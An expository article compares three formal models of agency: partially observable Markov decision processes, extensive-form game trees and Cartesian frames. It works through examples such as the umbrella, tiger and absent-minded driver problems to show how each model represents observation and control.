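# Formal frameworks for modelling agency: what each can and cannot express about control and observation

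## Three ways to model an agent and its environment

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person deciding what to take on a walk or a robot finding its way along a corridor. A formal model of an agent is a mathematical object that separates the agent's choices from everything else, called the environment, and specifies what happens for each combination of choice and environment. The line between the two is the agent-environment boundary. The modeller also has to decide what the agent can find out before it chooses and how much of the outcome depends on its choice.

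For decades, control engineers have used the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and game theorists have written games as trees or tables. A newer model, the Cartesian frame, comes from agent foundations, a small field that asks what makes something an agent. The same small problem can be expressed in all three models, and a POMDP can be converted mechanically into a Cartesian frame. But the models start from different basic notions, so "observe" and "control" mean slightly different things in each.

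### Where the models came from

The POMDP began as the problem of controlling a system using unreliable measurements. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, considered a system that moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend on a control signal. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (Bowyer, 2021) recounts that the controller receives only measurements of the state, which may be wrong. It can use every measurement so far, and it aims to minimise the expected total cost. Åström showed that this problem is equivalent to a fully observed one whose state is a probability distribution over the original states. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) credits Stratonovich and Dynkin alongside Åström for this idea. In Åström's version, the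 control signal did not affect the measurement. It can in the version that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

Game trees are older, with a definition by John von Neumann dating from 1928. *Extensive games and the problem of information* (Kuhn, 1953) extended it to the general form that game theorists still use. Drawing the tree of moves is easier than marking what each player knows on reaching a given point in it.

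Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Cartesian frames in a series of online posts in 2020, starting with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. Garrabrant objected that older models take "agent" and "environment" as given, connect them by one fixed channel for inputs and another for outputs, and commit the modeller to one way of dividing the world into variables. Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* (2020), a set of slides from that October, lists the framework's conceptual sources as Marcus Hutter's cybernetic agent model, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, presented part of the theory to philosophers. Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces, and the new name signals that they are being interpreted in terms of agents.

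### The decision process

Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by six ingredients:

- S, a finite set of states of the world
- A, a finite set of actions
- T, the transition function, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- R, the reward function, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
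- Ω, a finite set of observations
- O, the observation function, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after taking action a and landing in s′

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Running the process also requires a starting distribution over the states, and either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent acts, the environment moves to its next state, and the agent receives an observation. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards. If it could see the state directly, Ω and O would be unnecessary, and the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

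Since the agent cannot see the state, a good choice may depend on everything it has observed so far. A policy therefore assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might receive. It need not mention the agent's past actions, because the policy and the observations determine them. The number of policies grows quickly. With two actions, two observations and five steps, a policy must assign an action to each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 observation sequences, so there are 2³¹ policies, a little over two billion. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes the usual way around this, due to Åström, which is to replace the sequence of observations with a belief state, the agent's probability distribution over the hidden states.

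Suppose an agent is about to leave the house and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The states are rain (r) and sun (s), the actions are umbrella (u) and no umbrella (n), and T leaves the weather unchanged. Rain has probability 0.3. The penalty is 1 for carrying the umbrella and 5 for getting wet. The problem has one step.

In the first version, the agent chooses without seeing the weather. Carrying the umbrella has an expected reward of −1 and leaving it has 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5, so the agent should carry it. Ω and O make no difference here. In the definition above, every observation follows an action, so even a perfect observation of the weather would come too late to inform the choice.

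In the second version, the agent sees the weather before it acts. We can model this by adding an opening step in which the agent only looks, or by allowing an observation before the first action, as *Convergence of Probability Measures and Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2014) does. The initial observation is tidier because it adds no dummy action. The agent now has four policies: always carry the umbrella (−1), never carry it (−1.5), carry it only when it rains (−0.3), or carry it only when the sun shines (−2.2). Seeing the weather is worth 0.7 to the agent, because its best policy now yields −0.3 instead of −1.

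### The game

A game in extensive form is a finite tree. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) defines the nodes as histories, meaning positions together with the moves that led to them. Each history that is not an endpoint belongs to one player, who picks one of the outgoing branches. One of the players may be chance, which has no aims and picks branches with fixed, known probabilities. Every endpoint carries a payoff for each player other than chance. The definition also groups each player's histories into information sets, each containing histories that the player cannot tell apart when moving. A player's strategy, which is the same thing as a policy, selects one action at each information set.

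In the umbrella problem, a chance move first determines the weather, with probability 0.3 of rain and 0.7 of sun. The agent then chooses between two actions from one of two positions, so the tree has four endpoints. If the agent cannot see the weather, its two positions form a single information set, and it has two strategies. If it can see the weather, each position is its own information set, and it has 2 × 2 = 4 strategies. The branches, probabilities and payoffs are the same in both versions.

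The normal form of a game is a table with one row or column for each complete strategy of each player, and payoffs in the cells. The umbrella problem has only one real player, and the usual convention averages over chance moves, so its normal form has a single column. The blind version becomes a list of two numbers, −1 and −1.5, and the sighted version becomes a list of four. One could instead treat the weather as a second player with two strategies, "rain" and "sun", and no payoffs of its own. The table would then have a separate column for each kind of weather and would be very nearly a Cartesian frame.

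### The frame

Let W be a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at whatever level of detail the modeller has chosen. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function from A × E to W. The function maps each pair (a, e) to the resulting world, which Garrabrant and colleagues write a · e. The sets can be infinite. When they are finite, one can write the frame as a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

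The umbrella problem has four worlds: ur (umbrella and rain), us (umbrella and sun), nr (no umbrella and rain) and ns (no umbrella and sun). If the agent can't see the weather, the frame is a 2 × 2 matrix.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |

With sight of the weather it is a 4 × 2 matrix, as in Garrabrant's slides.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
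| u if and only if r | ur | ns |
| u if and only if s | nr | us |

W and E are the same in both matrices. The agent can see the weather in the larger one, which represents this ability only as two extra rows, with no separate term for the observation. The same change required an extra observation in the POMDP and a finer grouping of the agent's positions in the game tree.

This difference comes from what each model takes as primitive. A POMDP starts from a sequence of time steps in which the agent outputs actions and receives observations. A game starts from players, the moves available to them, and the information they have when they move. Because several players can share a game tree, the division between agent and environment depends on which player is treated as the agent. A frame's only basic assumption is that the agent can freely choose among its options. Garrabrant and colleagues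 connect this assumption with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true at will. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes an element of A as a way the agent can choose to be. Such an element may cover a lifetime of conduct, unlike a POMDP action, which is taken at a single time step.

### Turning a decision process into a frame

A POMDP with a fixed number of steps gives a frame whose rows are the agent's policies. Each column settles every chance event in advance: the state in which the world starts, the state that would follow each state and action at each step, and the observation that would come with each action and resulting state. Columns that rely on an event of probability zero can be left out. A policy and a column together therefore determine one history of states, actions and observations. That history goes in the cell,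 and W is the set of all such histories.

For example, in the umbrella problem with a fallible forecast, the agent hears a forecast of rain (R) or sun (S) before choosing. The forecast is right four times out of five. Each column specifies the actual weather, the forecast if it rains, and the forecast if it is sunny, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 columns. But the agent hears only the forecast specified for the actual weather, so the other forecast never affects a cell. The eight columns therefore form four pairs of identical columns, which leaves four distinct ones.

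| | r, R | r, S | s, R | s, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | urR | urS | usR | usS |
| n | nrR | nrS | nsR | nsS |
| u if and only if R | urR | nrS | usR | nsS |
| u if and only if S | nrR | urS | nsR | usS |

The theory permits deleting duplicates like these. Garrabrant and colleagues call two frames biextensionally equivalent if they match, up to relabelling, after repeated rows and columns are removed from each, and they generally treat equivalent frames as the same. Removing duplicates can make a frame much smaller. Kaelbling and colleagues use a toy example with four squares in a line, where the third is the goal. The robot starts on one of the other three squares and can try to go east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction, except that a move into a wall leaves it where it is. After each move, the robot learns only whether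 it is on the goal. Over two steps it has 8 policies. The recipe gives 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 columns, because there are three starting squares and, at each step, eight combinations of square and action, each with two possible outcomes. Most of those outcomes concern squares the robot never reaches, so removing duplicates leaves only 120 columns.

The phrase "every chance event" leaves the modeller a choice. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 whether or not the agent calls it. The recipe produces four columns, including one in which the coin lands heads if the agent calls and tails if it does not. Someone who thinks that calling cannot affect a coin would keep only the two columns in which it lands the same way regardless. Both frames fit the POMDP, because T gives probabilities for each action separately and does not specify how the results under different actions are related.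 The modeller can force the narrower reading by making the coin part of the starting state, as the umbrella problem does with the weather. The choice matters because the definitions of control and observation for frames depend on whole rows and whole columns.

Probabilities do not survive the translation. The sighted umbrella matrix is the same whether the chance of rain is 30 per cent or 99, and a one-in-a-million accident gets a column just like a near certainty. Rewards vanish too, so a person who enjoys getting wet has the same frame as one who hates it. Neither loss is hard to repair. A distribution over the columns brings back the probabilities, and a function from W to numbers brings back the rewards. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with the numbers already in place, a driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway:

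| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The basic definition leaves out utilities on purpose. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the theory is about which options an agent has, and questions about which one it should take can come later.

The explicit order of events is harder to restore. A cell can be a history that lists each step, but the theory uses only which cells are equal and which differ. Suppose a traveller must leave a butler one of four instructions the night before: always pack the umbrella, never pack it, pack it only if it rains, or pack it only if the sun shines. The traveller sees nothing and acts once. If the worlds record only the weather and the umbrella, this frame is again the 4 × 2 matrix of an agent who looks at the sky and then decides. The matrix also doesn't mark some rows as simple actions and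 others as conditional plans. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that "match the rain" and "match the sun" could equally be the basic options, which would make always carrying an umbrella the complicated policy.

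## Observation as a signal that updates a belief

In a POMDP, an observation is a signal whose probability depends on the hidden state, like the fallible forecast in the umbrella problem. The agent can seldom identify the state from such a signal, but it can use the signal to update its belief state.

### The belief update

Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Its new belief in each state s′ is

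b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

This is Bayes' rule, and the agent can apply it in three steps:

1. For each state s′, add up the chances of arriving there from every state the world might have been in. This is the sum in the formula, and it gives the predicted probability of s′ before the agent takes the observation into account.
2. Multiply by O(s′, a, o), the probability of receiving this observation in that state.
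3. Divide by the total over all states, Pr(o | a, b), so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The last step only rescales, so the new belief is proportional to the observation probability times the predicted state probability.

For example, the robot on four squares starts on one of the three non-goal squares, each equally likely, tries to go east, and learns that it has not reached the goal.

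| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Predicted after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| New belief after not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

If the robot goes east again and still doesn't see the goal, its belief that it is on square 4 rises to 0.736. Moving east from square 2 would probably have taken it to the goal, so not seeing the goal is evidence that it wasn't on square 2. The robot can work out which square it is probably on even though the three ordinary squares look exactly alike.

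### Why the belief is enough

An agent that keeps its belief up to date can discard the observations that led to it. The expected reward of an action is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by the belief. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each possible next observation and the belief that would follow it. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore offer the same expected reward for every plan the agent could adopt from then on. In statistical terms, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history.

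Summaries of the history other than the belief state can also be good enough for optimal action. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions that together guarantee this. The summary and the chosen action must determine the expected immediate reward and the probabilities of the summary's next value. The belief state always meets both conditions. A record of the last few observations often does not, because it leaves out earlier events that may be important.

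### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a reward, and at the start each arrangement has probability 0.5. The agent can open either door or listen. It scores 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, but the agent hears the tiger on the correct side only 85 per cent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem begins again.

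Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The tiger has not moved, so the predicted probabilities are the old ones, 0.5 for each side. Multiplying by the observation probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for left and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for right, and rescaling gives a belief of 0.85 in left. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the two products would have been equal and the belief would have gone back to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, so ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 different sequences of sounds but only eleven different beliefs.

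If the agent gives probability p to the tiger being on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100.

| Extra times heard on the left | Belief in left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

With one step left, listening is worth −1, so opening the door is better only when p exceeds 0.9. Below that threshold, the agent listens only because listening has the smallest expected loss, since it has no later choice for the observation to inform.

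With two steps left, the expected gain from listening starts to exceed its penalty. For example, an agent with a belief of 0.85 expects to lose 6.5 if it opens the door now. The tiger is then placed afresh, and with one step left the agent can do no better than listen, which brings the total to −7.5. If it listens first instead, it hears the tiger on the same side again with probability 0.745, which raises its belief to 0.97, and it opens the door for an expected 6.7. Otherwise its belief returns to 0.5 and it listens once more. The expected total is −1 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.7.

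Even with a belief of 0.97, an agent with two steps left does better to listen first (an expected reward of 6.6 against 5.7). Opening a door makes its knowledge of the tiger's location useless, so it does better to use the extra step to become more certain before opening one. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal policy always begins by listening when two or three steps remain, but with four or more it opens a door immediately for some beliefs.

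Over an unlimited run with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues' optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. Waiting for a lead of three would earn more per door, about 5.2 against 4.0 after subtracting the penalties for listening, but it would take 5.2 steps per door against 3.7, delaying the next door. Per step, without discounting, a lead of two earns about 1.08 and a lead of three about 0.98. When they reduced the accuracy of hearing to 65 per cent, the optimal policy required a lead of five.

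### What this account expresses well

A POMDP can represent how reliable an observation is. In the tiger problem, hearing that is right 85 per cent of the time and hearing that is right 65 per cent of the time have different observation functions and call for different policies, whereas a Cartesian frame would have the same cells in both cases. The belief state also records how sure the agent is. Over a long horizon, the agent should listen again when its belief is 0.85 and open a door when it is 0.97, but it could not distinguish these cases if it remembered only which door was more likely to hide the tiger.

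It also measures the value of learning in terms of reward. Listening has a negative reward and changes nothing in the world, so all its value comes from the better choices it makes possible. An agent that maximises expected reward will listen when this is worthwhile, without needing a separate drive for curiosity. The modeller also doesn't have to separate actions that gather information from those that change things. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, most actions do both. For example, a robot that drives into a wall loses time but also learns that it is in a dead end.

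In this model, a free signal can never lower the agent's expected reward. The expected reward of any fixed plan is a weighted average over the states, so plotted against the belief, it is a straight line. The agent picks the best plan at each belief, so the value of a belief is the upper edge of these lines, a curve that sags in the middle. Before listening, the agent's possible new beliefs average to its present one (0.85 and 0.15, equally likely, average to 0.5). The average height of the curve at the new beliefs is therefore at least its height at the present one. In the tiger problem, listening subtracts 1 from the reward, so it is worthwhile when the average gain in height exceeds 1. The guarantee can fail if the environment reacts to the agent's policy as well as to its actions.

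### What it takes for granted

The observation function is a fixed channel from states to signals, and the agent has to know it. An agent might believe its hearing is 85 per cent accurate when it is only 65 per cent accurate. After a lead of two, its belief is 0.97 and it opens a door, expecting to gain 6.7. The correct belief is 0.78, at which opening the door loses 14.7 on average. The update cannot correct this error because it treats O as given. A modeller could make the accuracy of the agent's hearing part of the hidden state, and the agent would then learn about it, but only through another fixed channel.

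The agent also needs a complete list of the hidden states. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this "a strong assumption". If the list contains only "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right", no amount of listening will lead the agent to suspect that there are two tigers. Adding that state with probability zero would not help, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so it would remain zero.

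Finally, the model subtracts 1 from the agent's reward for listening but nothing for calculating the new belief. This hardly matters with two doors, but the update sums over every state at every step. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) describes the exact calculation as intractable when the state space is large or continuous, so planning programs use approximations. Choosing the best action for each belief is even harder.

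An agent can sometimes act optimally without ever calculating a probability. In the tiger problem, the long-run policy needs only a counter that goes up when the agent hears the tiger on the left and down when it hears it on the right. But finding out that the counter should stop at two required solving the problem first, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that for some POMDPs no finite device of this kind is optimal.

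### Predictions in place of hidden states

In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed describing an agent's situation by what would happen if it took various actions, instead of by a list of hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen and hear left, then listen and hear right". Its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation, or PSR, is a set of tests whose predictions determine the prediction of every other test. In a linear PSR, the kind most of the theory covers, the prediction of every other test is a fixed weighted sum of the predictions of the tests in the set.

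In the tiger problem, the agent needs to track only the probability x that it will hear the tiger on the left if it listens. x starts at 0.5 and returns to 0.5 whenever the agent opens a door. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, x becomes 1 − 0.1275/x, and if it hears the tiger on the right, x becomes 0.1275/(1 − x), where 0.1275 is 0.85 × 0.15. Hearing left twice takes x from 0.5 to 0.745 and then to 0.829. An agent that believed the tiger was on the left with probability 0.85 and then 0.97 would make the same predictions, but neither formula includes the tiger's location.

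Littman and colleagues proved that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) extends this result using an infinite table with a row for every possible history, a column for every test, and the prediction of that test after that history in each cell. If every column is a weighted sum of some k columns, the tests heading those k columns make up a linear PSR. A POMDP with k states can only generate tables that need k columns or fewer. PSRs are strictly more general than finite POMDPs, because some tables need only three columns and yet no finite POMDP generates them. The weights in a PSR can be negative, while a POMDP's parameters must all be probabilities.

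Nonlinear PSRs can also be much smaller than POMDPs. Singh and colleagues mention a row of k bits where the agent sees only the leftmost bit and can flip it or rotate the row left or right. A POMDP needs a state for every setting of the bits, which is 1,024 states for ten bits, while eleven tests are enough for a nonlinear PSR.

So PSRs remove the second presupposition, the list of hidden states, but keep a form of the fixed channel. Each history and action must still determine the probabilities of the next observation, and the modeller must still choose the sets of actions and observations in advance. PSRs also still treat the calculation as taking no time or effort.

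Removing the hidden states can also make it impossible to represent rewards accurately. Littman and colleagues set out to predict only the environment, not rewards. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, add rewards and give an example in which an agent goes back and forth along a corridor of five cells, picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. It is rewarded for loading when empty and unloading when full. It can observe roughly where it is but not whether it is carrying anything. No test can distinguish a full agent from an empty one in the same cell, so the PSR merges the two. The closest approximation to the rewards then gives half a point for being at either end, full or empty, and the best policy under that approximation is to walk to one end and stay there. Under the real rewards, this policy scored 0.6 on average,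 compared with 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for choosing actions at random.

A POMDP avoids this failure because its belief state includes whether the agent is loaded, which the agent can work out from its own past actions. Baisero and Amato found the same kind of failure in 8 of 63 standard problems, including a variant of the tiger problem. They fix it by adding predictions of future reward to the predictions of future observations, which restores the optimal policy without bringing back the hidden states. Another remedy is to let the agent observe its rewards, though Baisero and Amato object that this can change the problem, since the agent can then use rewards as clues to the hidden state. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach for text-based environments, where the learned summary of the history only has to preserve differences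 that affect future observations and rewards.

These results show that a belief or a set of predictions is enough for good action, but not whether an agent needs one to act well. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that it does if its tasks include enough bets on future observations. For example, suppose two agents in the tiger problem must bet on the side of the next sound, and one has just heard the tiger on the left and the other on the right. Each can win with probability 0.745 by betting on the side it just heard. If their memories were in the same state, they would bet the same way, and their average chance of winning would be 0.5, about a third lower. Agents whose shortfall is much smaller than that must therefore have different memories after the two histories. Nayebi's theorems extend this reasoning to average performance over many bets and to agents that choose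 at random. They cover only differences that the bets test, and the tiger-counter would satisfy them as well as an explicit probability would.

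## Observation as a limit on which positions a player can tell apart

A POMDP lists the signals an agent might receive. A game tree has no signals and instead represents observation by grouping positions into information sets. A player who is about to move cannot tell apart positions in the same set.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, note that a player who cannot tell the positions in a set apart may still form a belief about which one the game has reached. Every position in the set must offer the same actions, since the player could otherwise use the difference to tell them apart. A strategy must also choose the same action throughout the set, or the set would have no effect. For example, a traveller who cannot tell rain from sun cannot follow the plan "umbrella in the rain, no umbrella in the sun".

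In the tiger problem, one round of listening leads to four positions, because the tiger can be on either side and the agent can hear it on either side. The agent knows only what it heard, so there are two information sets, each with one position for each location of the tiger. These sets are the same whether the agent's hearing is right 85 per cent of the time or 65. The tree records that accuracy in the probabilities on the branches where chance moves.

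### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

A modeller can put two positions in the same information set even if the player could tell them apart earlier in the game, which means the player has forgotten something. To rule this out, Piccione and Rubinstein define a player's experience at a position as the sequence of information sets the player has passed through and the actions the player took there. A player has perfect recall if the player's experience is the same at all positions in the same information set.

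Perfect recall can preserve distinctions that do not affect the best action. In the tiger problem, each sequence of sounds has its own information set, although many sequences lead to the same belief. Merging sequences with the same belief would not lower the expected reward, but it would break perfect recall, because "left, then right" and "right, then left" pass through different sets on the way to the same belief.

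Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, partly because it simplifies randomising. A player using a mixed strategy picks a complete strategy at random before the game and then follows it. A player using a behavioural strategy makes a separate random choice at each move, with fixed probabilities for each information set. By Kuhn's theorem, if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, meaning one that reaches each position in the tree with the same probability. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks omit: if every mixed strategy has such an equivalent, the game has perfect recall.

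The theorem needs perfect recall because a mixed strategy can link choices made at different times. Suppose a player goes left or right, forgets which, and then goes left or right again. A mixed strategy can pick "left both times" half the time and "right both times" the other half. No behavioural strategy can do this. If the player goes left with probability a at the first choice and b at the second, then "left, right" has probability a(1 − b) and "right, left" has probability (1 − a)b. Both are zero only if a and b are both 0 or both 1, and then the player makes the same pair of moves in every play of the game. *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) uses a one-player counterexample with these same probabilities.

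A player who remembers the first choice can toss a coin for it and then repeat it. More generally, the behavioural probability of an action is calculated from the complete strategies that could lead the player to the information set. It is the share of their total probability that belongs to strategies choosing the action there. With perfect recall, the same strategies lead to every position in the set, so one share is correct for all of them. For the forgetful player, strategies that begin with "left" lead to one position and strategies that begin with "right" lead to the other, and the two positions need different second moves. A player who has drawn the strategy "left both times" can still repeat the first move without remembering it. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, a 1994 dissertation from Virginia Tech, describes this as information that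 the strategy contains and the information sets do not.

An information set also assumes that the player can conceive of every position in it, much as a POMDP assumes a complete list of hidden states. Foo and Schipper drop this assumption. In their games, a player who is unaware of a possible move has an information set in a smaller tree that leaves the move out. Perfect recall still guarantees that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, provided that players never invent false past events to explain how they reached their position. The converse generally fails.

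### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example involves a stronger kind of forgetting that they call absentmindedness, in which a single path through the tree passes through the same information set twice. A driver is planning a trip home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who passes both ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The two junctions look the same, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other.

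Both junctions are in one information set, so the driver has only two pure strategies. Always exiting gives a payoff of 0, and always continuing gives 1. Getting home requires continuing at one junction and exiting at the other, which no pure strategy allows. A mixed strategy can't get the driver home either, because it is only a random choice between the two pure strategies, made before the trip.

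A behavioural strategy can, because the driver randomises afresh at each junction. If the driver continues with probability p, the expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would give 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with showing that a single decision-maker can gain from randomising in this way only if the problem involves absentmindedness.

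*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the practical example of a recommendation system running on many phones that cannot communicate for a day. If every copy follows the same pure strategy, all users see the same content and the designers learn very little. If each copy randomises, the designers can compare different content.

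### Should the driver change the plan?

Suppose the driver sets out with the best plan, p = 2/3, and comes to a junction. The driver learns nothing new from this, since every trip passes at least one junction, but can now ask which junction it is. On this plan, every trip reaches the first junction and two-thirds of trips reach the second, so the first junction accounts for 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of all junction visits.

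Suppose the driver considers a new value of p, to apply at this junction and any later one. The expected payoff is 4p − 3p² if this is the first junction and 4 − 3p if it is the second. The average of these, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, reaches its maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. So the driver wants to exit with twice the planned probability, despite having no new information and no change in preferences. But a driver who used p = 1/3 from the start would average only 1, less than the 4/3 from the original plan. The only plan the driver would not want to change by this reasoning is p = 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

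In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one junction can choose the action only there, and must take the action at the other junction as given. Suppose the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now then gives an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. A driver who has just passed the first junction can expect 2, so continuing now gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well. Neither action is better, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had considered the same approach and proved that the best plan always passes this test.

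Inferior plans can also pass the test. Suppose the forgetful player who chooses left or right twice earns 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 otherwise. If the player expects to go left on the other occasion, going right on this one would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Going left both times therefore passes the test, although it earns half as much as the best plan.

Other replies also arrive at p = 2/3. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa objects to the tree itself, arguing that no information set should contain two positions on the same path. Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may reach a junction first. In the only equilibrium where they behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), points out another equilibrium, in which one agent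 always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, more than any strategy achieves in the original problem. Halpern assumes that the driver reconsiders only at the first junction. The driver then assigns probability 1, instead of 0.6, to being there, and 2/3 is again the best choice. Piccione and Rubinstein found this assumption hard to make sense of, because a driver at the second junction has just as much reason to reconsider.

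Wei Dai, in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver should not simply remember or recalculate the best plan and carry it out. Updateless decision theory takes this approach, selecting a policy by its expected payoff from the outset without using the probability of being at the first junction.

Tewolde and colleagues show that a driver can also use such a probability without error if it is paired with the right assumption about what a choice affects. Causal decision theory, in which the driver's choice affects only the present junction, goes with a belief that counts visits, as Aumann, Hart and Perry's does. Evidential decision theory, in which choosing a value of p is evidence that the driver uses the same value at every junction, goes with a belief that counts each trip once, however many junctions it passes. The expected payoff is then 4p − 3p² again. Under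 either pairing, the driver has no reason to deviate from the plan that was best at the outset. Mismatched pairs can give the driver a reason to deviate. As a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, if the driver counts visits but assumes the same p at every junction, the best value appears to be about 0.53, because the calculation counts trips past both junctions twice, although each yields only one payoff.

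Most of the replies agree on the number but disagree about the reason for it. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that each reply resolves the problem by adding an assumption that is not in the game tree, about whether the driver can plan in advance or how far a change of plan extends. Information sets specify which positions the driver cannot tell apart, but not which of the driver's other actions a choice at the junction controls. With perfect recall this omission makes no difference, because a plan that is best at the start remains best throughout.

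### What players know between moves

Even with perfect recall, a classical game tree leaves out much of what players observe. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) points out that the tree has information sets only for the player about to move. One of its examples is Kuhn poker, in which two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player then decides whether to bet another chip. There are six possible deals, which the tree groups into three information sets according to the first player's card. The second player has also seen a card, but the tree does not record this until the second player's turn.

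The tree also does not separate public from private observations. An observation is public if the way players receive it makes it obvious that it is common knowledge, as when a dealer turns a card face up. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two people can know the same thing without its being public. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a traveller who would like a lift from the airport and a friend who would be happy to provide one. Even if each knows what the other wants, the traveller should probably take a taxi unless they have talked about it.

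This information cannot always be recovered from the tree. Suppose someone tosses a coin, the first player moves without seeing it, and then the second player moves. In one version, only the second player sees the coin before the second move. In another, both players see it together between the two moves. The classical tree is the same for both versions, because the first player never moves again. Kovařík and colleagues found that even the best existing method of reconstructing public information gave strange results in poker. Along one sequence of play in Texas hold 'em, it produced five public states instead of the expected twelve, and they did not match the rounds of the game.

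Their remedy is the factored-observation stochastic game, which resembles a POMDP with several players. In each world state, one or more players act, possibly at the same time. Their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and each player's reward. After every transition, each player receives a private observation, which may be empty, and everyone receives the same public observation. In Kuhn poker, the cards are private observations and the bets are public ones.

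Information sets can then be derived from the observations. A player's information state is the sequence of that player's actions and observations so far, and an information set contains all the histories that produce the same information state. Since observations arrive after every transition, players have information sets even when they are not moving. A public set contains all the histories with the same sequence of public observations. In Kuhn poker, all six deals are in one public set after the first player bets. For each player, the card they hold divides this set into three information sets of two deals each.

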